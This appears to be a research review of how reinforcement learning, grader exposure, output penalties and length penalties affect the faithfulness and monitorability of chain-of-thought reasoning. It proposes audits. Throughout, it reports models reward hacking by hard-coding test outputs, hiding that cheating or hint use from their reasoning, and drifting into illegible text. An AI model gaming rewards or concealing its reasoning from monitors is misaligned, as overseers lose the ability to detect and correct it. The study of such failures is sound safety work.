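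CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one task, which involves a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate grids.

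In the study's most informative control, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, but it was 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The first group of tasks evidently needed no written reasoning, and in that case the reward does not influence the text.

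Both measures have weaknesses. A low CIR, like an early forced answer, shows that the answer was available early, but the text may still have influenced it. SR also depends on style. "Reverse each row, then keep the last two columns" could be an exact account of the method and useful to anyone who can see the grid, but GPT-4o-mini can't get an answer from it without seeing the question.

### Disclosure rises early and then stalls

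Hint tests give more favorable results at first. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models disclosed hints increasingly often early in this kind of training, but disclosure then levelled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* summarises such results as showing that faithfulness plateaus well before it is complete.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked into when the early rise occurs. Monitorability here means how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what influenced the model. Their observer was another language model, and their main score was

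g-mean² = (share of influenced chains flagged) × (share of other chains cleared)

An observer that flags 80% of the chains in which a hint mattered and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. The researchers trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different kinds of problem. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning. The table gives average gains on science, code and general-knowledge tests.

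| Training problems | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between the columns is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the first column takes the best result among several noisy checkpoints, which inflates the gain, and the second starts from that peak. The differences between kinds of training data are harder to dismiss. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science problems even slightly lowered its score on science questions, and it lowered the score on code questions much more.

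Xiong and colleagues doubt that the gains came from models relying more on their reasoning. Checkpoints with higher scores tended to have more predictable outputs, and when writing their answers they paid more attention to the prompt and less to the reasoning. A model that attends closely to the prompt may mention a hint more often without using its reasoning more. But attention weights are weak evidence of what affects an answer. A more direct test changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For the larger model, checkpoints that did well on the hint tests mostly did well on this one too. The results agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

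The two largest training runs with published results are OpenAI's. Across 24 test environments, monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and then changed little. OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that this training did not materially degrade monitorability at the scale of the time, but noted that it had only two runs to go on and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Newer models are harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its own chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The two models may differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show that outcome rewards caused the decline. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026)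 reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The 2025 result is still good evidence about those two runs, but it is no longer a reliable guide to frontier models.

### Genuine and decorative reasoning in 16 models

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is what separates genuine reasoning from decorative reasoning. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, measuring necessity (how often removing one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer) and sufficiency (how often the model reached the same answer from one sentence alone). They call reasoning genuine if it raises accuracy and single sentences matter, scaffolding if it raises accuracy but no particular sentence matters, and decorative if it doesn't raise accuracy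 and no particular sentence matters.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 11.1% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
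| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty class o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models as trained by reinforcement learning, and most of the others in the study as general-purpose or as only having "thinking" text. They acknowledge exceptions. On medical questions, o4-mini's necessity was only 24%. MiniMax-M2.5 relied on single sentences even though it is not in the reinforcement learning group, and Nemotron-Ultra did so in maths but not in sentiment.

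The o4-mini figures look like a measurement error. The sentiment task has two labels, positive and negative, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Given a single sentence, o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. Most of its replies probably contained no valid label, and the scoring counted them as changed answers. It is much less likely that the model reversed its judgment almost every time.

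The grouping has problems too. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 learned by imitating the full model's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own. GPT-OSS-120B did have it, but counts as general-purpose. Basu and Chakraborty say they classified Grok-4 partly by its behavior because its developer has not disclosed how it was trained. The argument is therefore circular for Grok-4, because its decorative reasoning was used to place it in the group that is supposed to reason decoratively. The study does show that reliance on the text varies widely between models, and between tasks for the same model, but it provides little evidence on whether reinforcement learning is the cause.

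### When the language itself drifts

A model can depend on reasoning text that readers can't follow. Language drift occurs when a model's use of words moves away from ordinary human usage. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trace the idea to Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), who trained pairs of language models on a game in which one describes an object and the other has to pick it out. Both models were rewarded when the choice was right, and some words changed meaning during training. As with the private codes between selectors and predictors, success required only that one network could use the other's output.

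In a reasoning model, the same network writes the text and reads it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained with outcome rewards, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found passages in GPT-5's reasoning such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), who found illegible stretches in the reasoning of several frontier models. Removing them lowered performance considerably, so the models were using text that people couldn't read. But deployed models go through several kinds of training, and these observations don't show which kind produced the strange text.

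Sullivan and Koller try to isolate the effect of the reward mathematically. Let P be the distribution of reasoning z and answers y that people would write for a question x. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over x of D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the model gives ever less probability to something that people would write.

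Their first theorem is that training on an outcome reward allows unlimited drift. Expected reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, so a model can move nearly all its reasoning into strange text without losing reward, provided it answers as well as before. Their second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on drift. Its loss also covers the reasoning text, so if the loss never rises during training, the probability of any text that could occur in the data can't fall to zero. The limit can still be enormous. If the fine-tuning data contained certain human phrasings a million times less often than people use them, the limit could be about a million times the starting loss. The researchers also say that a proof that training permits drift doesn't show that drift will happen.

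Under a third theorem, any cap on drift also caps the expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning can't be kept readable without losing some performance at the frontier. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would but is right 99% of the time, whichever chain it writes. Its drift is 0.14. If it is right 99.9999% of the time, its drift is 1.06, and the drift keeps growing as the errors disappear, even though the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift may lie entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning would be wrong, so a model that wrote it and still answered correctly must be using the words in a new sense. But a model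 could instead write a correct argument in plain language, which would be readable and still count as drift, because people rarely produce such arguments for those problems.

Their experiments are more useful. They expected language drift mainly on novel tasks, where a model has to discover new behavior instead of using what it can already do. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with five seeds each for reinforcement learning and for supervised fine-tuning. Three other models then read growing portions of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. The last column of the table compares how well these readers did with text from the two training methods. A negative value means the text from supervised fine-tuning was easier to follow.

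| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct answer even if the model then went on to generate another question. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning came from learning to stop, so the task was already mostly familiar to it, and its text was no harder to read than after fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their text was harder to read than after fine-tuning. One Llama chain, for example, confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. The pattern held across checkpoints of similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs were also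 worse at reading one another's chains than the fine-tuned models were, which suggests that each run changed the model's writing in a different way.

However, the fine-tuned models had imitated worked solutions that spell out every calculation. That alone might make their text easier to follow, even if reinforcement learning made no model's text harder to follow. The novelty explanation also relies on comparing one model with two others, which came from different developers and had different pretraining.

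### What could reconcile the results

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a version of the mistake test on correct solutions. An inserted error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (where its ordinary accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on a general-knowledge test (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%). The kinds of error also differed between tests, but when the researchers inserted numerical errors into a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% carried through to the answer. These results agree with Yu and colleagues' control. When a model can manage without the text, rewarding only the answer does little to keep the text useful.

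Yet Xiong and colleagues found that chains disclosed hints less on harder questions. The two findings are compatible, because a model that struggles with a problem may depend both on its written steps and on a hint that they don't mention. When the smaller model trained on maths problems that it rarely solved, the reward gave it little to learn from, and its average monitorability score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 when it trained on easy ones.

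The starting model also matters. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, a stronger model, without the final answers.

| Worked solutions | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
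| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also ended higher with more worked solutions, at 50% to 63% compared with about 30% with none. The reward can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes, so a few dozen examples of useful working gave it useful working to reinforce.

The choice of training problems can have as large an effect as the length of training. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of instruction-following training to models already trained on everything else, the peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller. Raising the limit on response length during maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. In models that process images and text, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* found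 that adding altered examples to the training data made the reasoning more consistent on some tests with false captions, but consistency still fell behind accuracy.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from chance differences between runs and from the tests themselves. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated training with an accuracy reward on three seeds and found larger differences between those runs than between different reward schemes. It also found that edits to the reasoning changed answers mostly by disturbing the format rather than by changing the content.

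### Training the answer to go through the text

A developer can keep the outcome reward and change how the model learns from it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A as points on a route. In faithful reasoning, they argue, information travels from P to C to A and does not skip C. That gives three requirements:

- The chain should be sufficient, so that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer: H(A | C) is low.
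- It should be complete, so that the prompt adds almost nothing once the chain is known: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- It should be necessary, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

To estimate the last two, they measured how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in the prompt and in the chain. They checked these gradient-based measures on two models that disclosed an influential hint in 89.4% and 54.3% of cases. The measures ranked the two models correctly, but a useless measure would do so half the time.

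Jia and colleagues tried four ways of weakening the direct route from the prompt to the answer. All four change only the weight update, not the sampled attempts or the rewards. One blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during the update, and another blocks only the learning signal along that path. A third, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt to make it a less reliable source. The fourth, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the reasoning text contribute to the weight changes. The model still computes its output as usual, but training can't directly teach the answer positions to pick up a hint.

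In the first test, a model with 1 billion parameters learned arithmetic from problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning rarely contained the guessed number. With all four methods, the number appeared in the reasoning substantially more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

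The mention rate is an unreliable measure here. A guess is right in three-quarters of the problems, so a chain that simply works out the correct answer will usually contain the guessed number as well. A second measurement avoids this. The researchers changed the guess in the prompt, then changed it in the chain, and compared how far each edit shifted the answer probabilities:

score = (shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

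A shift of 0.6 from the chain and 0.2 from the prompt gives a score of 0.5. Under ordinary training, the score became more negative as the prompt increasingly outweighed the chain. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, it stayed near zero or above.

The second experiment gave a 4-billion-parameter model faulty programs to repair and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. Under every training method, the models learned to cheat by listing the expected output for each visible test. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning described a genuine search for bugs and almost never showed the list. CoT Gradient, FACT and blocked attention did not reduce the cheating, but they made the list appear in the reasoning much more often. Blocking only the learning signal did not help. The results were similar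 with a 12-billion-parameter model.

A chain can meet all three requirements and still explain nothing. If it consists only of "the answer is C", it determines the answer, the prompt adds no more information, and changing the chain changes the answer. Yet it omits the fact that a professor suggested C. The methods discourage the model from going straight from the prompt to the answer, but a hint in the prompt can still determine what the chain contains.

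The third test partly addresses this by measuring whether the chain acknowledges the hint. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy and in how often the model followed the hints. As ordinary training went on, chains that followed a hint acknowledged it less often. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgment held steady, and a looser measure, whether the chain reflected the hint, levelled off at around 90%.

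Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. After reinforcement learning, they train the model in a separate stage to increase the information shared between its reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability.

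## When training pressure reaches the reasoning text by accident

Anwar and colleagues report that leading AI developers avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while showing less of it in the text. But developers can apply this pressure by accident. A grader may receive the reasoning by mistake, or a penalty on the final output may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. A length penalty can also remove reasoning steps regardless of their content.

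### A grader that sees the reasoning

Many reinforcement learning runs use a grader, a language model that reads each attempt and gives it a score that feeds into the reward. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program and, in two attempts, hard-codes the expected test outputs instead. This is reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The reasoning in one attempt mentions the trick, while the reasoning in the other describes a search for the bug. A grader that sees only the programs gives both attempts 6 out of 10. A grader that also sees the reasoning might give 2 to the attempt that mentions the trick and 6 to the other. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the trick, but it can still earn 6 points by using the trick without mentioning it.

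OpenAI built a system to detect whether graders had seen a model's reasoning during training. It scanned past runs and found that this had happened during part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's general monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

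The reviewer, who works at an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern. Some doubt remains, partly because the comparison could miss a small effect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If a change of wording alters 3% of scores, for example, an effect of the reasoning on 1% of scores could go unnoticed.

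In one of Redwood's scenarios, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalize 0.0015% of the total (0.015 × 0.001). Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the penalized attempts would still contain 150 million tokens. The model could learn to leave out this one topic without visibly changing a general score.

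OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the experiments did not substantially change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but a rarely mentioned topic may be more sensitive to grading.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Graders saw the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models.

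Google measured a much larger effect in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Silent reward hacks, which the reasoning did not mention, rose from 11.2% of all reward hacks at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

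If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Words about hacking fell much more steeply, so the chains that still mentioned it probably did so more briefly.

The comparison run makes this better causal evidence than a before-and-after measurement, although there was only one pair of runs. In the quoted passage, Cheng does not say whether the exposure was a mistake.

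The OpenAI and Google results are compatible. The pressure on the reasoning text depends on how often a grader sees it and how much it changes the score. The OpenAI grader that saw the reasoning scored a small share of attempts and seems to have responded little to it. Google's comparison suggests that in its run, mentioning a hack did affect the reward. Google also counted how often one behavior went unmentioned in the reasoning, while OpenAI relied largely on a general score, which could miss a change confined to one topic. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence against a broad loss of monitorability, but weak evidence that its models still mention everything they would have mentioned without this pressure.

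### Penalties on the output that spread to the reasoning

A penalty can affect a model's reasoning text even if no grader sees that text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two mechanisms for this effect and credits them to Marks and colleagues, who call it feedback spillover.

Conditional spillover occurs because the reasoning influences the output. Suppose a model always cheats on a task. Its final message admits the cheating 60% of the time when its reasoning mentions it, and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. The developer subtracts one point for each admission, perhaps because users find the messages odd. The average penalty is then 0.6 points when the reasoning mentions the cheating and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the two cases are equally common at first, the overall average penalty is 0.35, so reasoning that mentions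 the cheating scores 0.25 below average and reasoning that omits it scores 0.25 above. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention the cheating in its reasoning, but doesn't discourage the cheating itself.

Parametric spillover occurs because the same weights generate both the reasoning and the final message. An update that makes the word "cheat" less likely in final messages can also make it less likely in the reasoning, even if the reasoning had no influence on the message.

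A researcher could separate these effects by changing what the penalty updates. If only the output positions contribute to the update, any change in the reasoning must come from the shared weights. If separate networks write the reasoning and the output, only conditional spillover remains. CoT Gradient, a method from Jia and colleagues, lets only the reasoning positions contribute to weight changes. Under an output penalty, this might make conditional spillover worse, because the model could reduce its losses only by writing different reasoning.

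*A Concrete Roadmap* cites Marks and colleagues' finding that penalising mentions of cheating in a model's output can also suppress them in its reasoning while the cheating continues. Anwar and colleagues cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less open, and that this effect can carry over to tasks the model never trained on. Redwood thinks such spillover may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did, though this is a judgment rather than a measured result. It raises the same possibility about fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, since a new model could inherit any changes already made to their reasoning.

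Ordinary product requirements could cause spillover. For example, a bank might penalise a model for mentioning religion in letters to loan applicants. The model's reasoning might then stop mentioning religion too, even if an applicant's religion still changed the decision.

### Length penalties

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often train models to write less. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a penalty on the length of the whole response does not distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. Its alternative penalises steps more heavily the less they raise the model's probability of the correct answer. This shortened reasoning by 56.3% on average and improved accuracy by 4.3%. But a sentence such as "the professor suggests C" does not raise the probability of the correct answer if C is wrong. This kind of penalty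 could therefore penalise most heavily the disclosures that hint tests are designed to detect.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of pressuring models to shorten their reasoning. The team trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems.

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed limit before marking it, so responses already within the limit feel no pressure.
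- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts points for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares attempts at the same problem. The shortest correct attempt gains up to half a point before weighting and the longest loses up to half a point, so the pressure continues for as long as lengths differ.

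They then measured normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model, on the seven datasets from Mayne and colleagues. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but it did not depend only on the length of the reasoning.

| Model and method | Reduction in length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
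| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering NSG.

Less consistent answers explain much of the loss. The researchers used ten answers to each question to estimate the highest NSG possible given a model's inconsistency. This ceiling was 64% to 73% for the original models and fell by up to 26 points after training. In most settings where NSG fell, the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss. Changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less with changes in length (0.46). However, the 15 settings come from only nine trained models, so these correlations rest on less evidence than they appear to.

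The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" to questions about diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. In its reasoning, it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, in about half for prediabetic patients, and in a quarter for those with normal glucose. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

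Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the models less predictable, rather than making their reasoning text worse. This is still drift, because the behavior changed while the text describing it stayed much the same. The reasoning continued to present prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, even though the model's answers no longer reliably followed it.

The reasoning text also became less useful on the questions that matter most for an explanation, those in which a small change to the patient changes the model's answer. On these questions, observers were already 2 to 3 points less accurate with the original models' reasoning than without it. Training lowered observers' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

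Not every dataset got worse. On predictions about bank customers, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised NSG by around 20 points.

Disclosure of outside influences declined less. In one test, the models learned a user's preferences before giving advice, and the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08. In another, medical questions included a cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular wrong answer. Scores for most of the trained models fell by 0.1 or less, but scores for all three models trained with the 512-token target fell by more than 0.2.

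The amount by which training shortened the reasoning mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

With that target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% originally. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue as if it merely confirmed a clinical argument in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would count these mentions as disclosures, although they misrepresent the cue's role.

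Earlier results were also mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, and Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that it reduced monitorability in toy tasks. The amount of compression may explain part of this disagreement.

### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output

The repair stage that Anwar and colleagues propose rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, the aim is to increase the mutual information

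I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H measures uncertainty, so this is how much the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when the reader already has the prompt. To estimate it, the model writes n chains and outputs for each prompt. The reward for chain i compares the probability of its output oᵢ after that chain with the average over all n chains:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

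Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.4, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. A skip-step model would give the answer the same probability after every chain, so its reward would be zero.

Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative chains. They also limit how far the model's outputs after a given chain can move from the starting model's outputs after the same chain. This discourages private codes in which old wording takes on a new meaning.

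To test the method on compressed reasoning, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps. A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on readability and on how fully it covered the reasoning needed to reach the output. The table gives the combined scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and competition maths (AIME). These scores are for the looser of two limits on how far outputs could move.

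| Test | Original | Compressed | After repair | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.68 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Average recovery exceeded half in only six of 12 combinations of test, starting checkpoint and limit, which falls short of the "most or all" in the paper's abstract. Compression had done modest damage, and rewarding longer reasoning was a competitive alternative. But length isn't the whole explanation, because among GPQA-Diamond chains of similar length, the repaired models scored 3.50 and the compressed ones 3.40.

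### Does informative mean faithful?

A chain of thought that states only the final answer could score well here without explaining anything, as it could under Jia and colleagues' requirements. Anwar and colleagues tested this on 50 science questions by replacing the repaired model's reasoning with its answer. The bare answer scored 0.103 per output token and the full reasoning scored 0.100, a difference well within the margin of error. Full reasoning followed by the answer scored 0.105.

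The researchers note that a bare answer did not reach the theoretical maximum and that the model kept writing substantive reasoning. But the reward gave the model almost no reason to prefer reasoning to a bare answer, so that preference probably came from earlier training, perhaps with help from the limit on output changes. Copying did not explain the gains, since deleting copied answers from the chains hardly changed monitorability.

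The objective also provides little reward for disclosing a hint. If the prompt says that a professor favors C, anyone who reads it already knows this, so repeating it is informative only if it shows that the model will follow the professor. A plausible but unsound argument for C could be just as informative about the model's answer.

A model can also increase the mutual information by varying its outputs more from one chain to the next, which raises H(O | X). Accuracy held steady or improved on MMLU-Pro and AIME, but answers could still have become less consistent, which is the main problem Lewis-Lim and colleagues found. If every chain leads confidently to the same one-token answer, the reward is close to zero even when the model uses its reasoning.

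Direct tests of faithfulness gave encouraging but uneven results. In a coding model whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, the reasoning often described a general solution while the program listed the test outputs. Repair raised agreement between reasoning and program from 6.8% to 78.6%, and the reasoning's causal importance from 0.022 to 0.135. It also changed the model's behavior. The share of programs that really solved the task rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model more often wrote reasoning that the degraded model would also have turned into correct code. Among the programs that still cheated, the reasoning matched the program in 88 cases and did not match it in 56.

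On tests with harmful requests, agreement between the reasoning and the output rose by 9.3 and 6.5 points on two of three benchmarks, but the reasoning's causal importance did not improve. In these tests, the reasoning may have become a better description of a decision made elsewhere in the network. By this report's definition, that could still make it more faithful, but only if the reasons it gives are the real ones, which agreement with the output doesn't establish.

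### Checks before and during training

1. **Trace what each grader receives.** Before training, put a unique nonsense string in the reasoning of some test attempts and search every grader's input for it. Repeat this whenever someone changes a grader or its instructions, and scan the logs of past runs as OpenAI did.

2. **Score the same attempts with and without the reasoning.** Redwood suggests dividing the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of the reward. An average can hide a strong reaction to a rare topic, so the sample should include a few hundred chains that mention cheating, a hint or anything else whose disclosure matters. If such mentions occur in 0.1% of chains, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten.

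3. **Keep a comparison run.** Start two short runs from the same checkpoint, one with the suspected pressure and one without. For an output penalty, the comparison run should omit only that penalty. Repeat both with several seeds if possible.

4. **Count behavior and disclosure separately.** A fall in words about cheating could mean less cheating or less disclosure. The share of cheating that goes unmentioned distinguishes the two, provided that the auditor detects cheating from the output and not from the reasoning. A rise like Google's, from 11.2% to 36.4%, would show up clearly with 100 hacks per checkpoint. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 1,200 at each checkpoint for an 80% chance of success.

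5. **Compare shortened reasoning with the original model's.** Report the ceiling on NSG along with the score, and report separately the questions on which a small change alters the answer. Hint tests should become more frequent as the reasoning shrinks relative to its original length.

6. **Use tests that played no part in the repair.** After training for informative reasoning, an auditor should delete copied answers, edit the steps, plant hints and measure consistency again. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, provide most of OpenAI's test datasets and code for the score, along with a filter that makes results less sensitive to random changes in answers.

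## Asking a model for its own reasons

An auditor can also ask a model why it gave an answer, or which factors it weighs in a decision. These self-reports are easy to collect and require no access to activations. But the model generates them with a further computation, which may have no connection to the one that produced the answer.

### How a self-report can be wrong without deceit

In Barez and colleagues' example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 one way but said it had carried the 1. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum, at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95.

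Anthropic suggests that the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic without any such guide. If a training example consists of a question x, an answer y and a person's explanation e, the loss is

L = −ln p(y | x) − ln p(e | x, y)

Any internal method that gets the right answer lowers the first term. The second falls when the model predicts what a person would write, and a person adding 36 and 59 would write that they carried the 1. Neither term depends on whether the explanation matches the method. If one model carries the 1 and another estimates the sum, training on the same examples will lead both to produce the explanation about carrying, which is accurate only for the model that carries.

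For the explanation to be deceitful, the part of the model that writes it would need access to the true method, and the model would have to state a different one. Nothing in the addition example suggests that this happened. However, the researchers traced how the model reached the answer, not how it produced the explanation, so they inferred the separation between the two from the explanation's content. Their method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

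### Early models that wrote reasons with their labels

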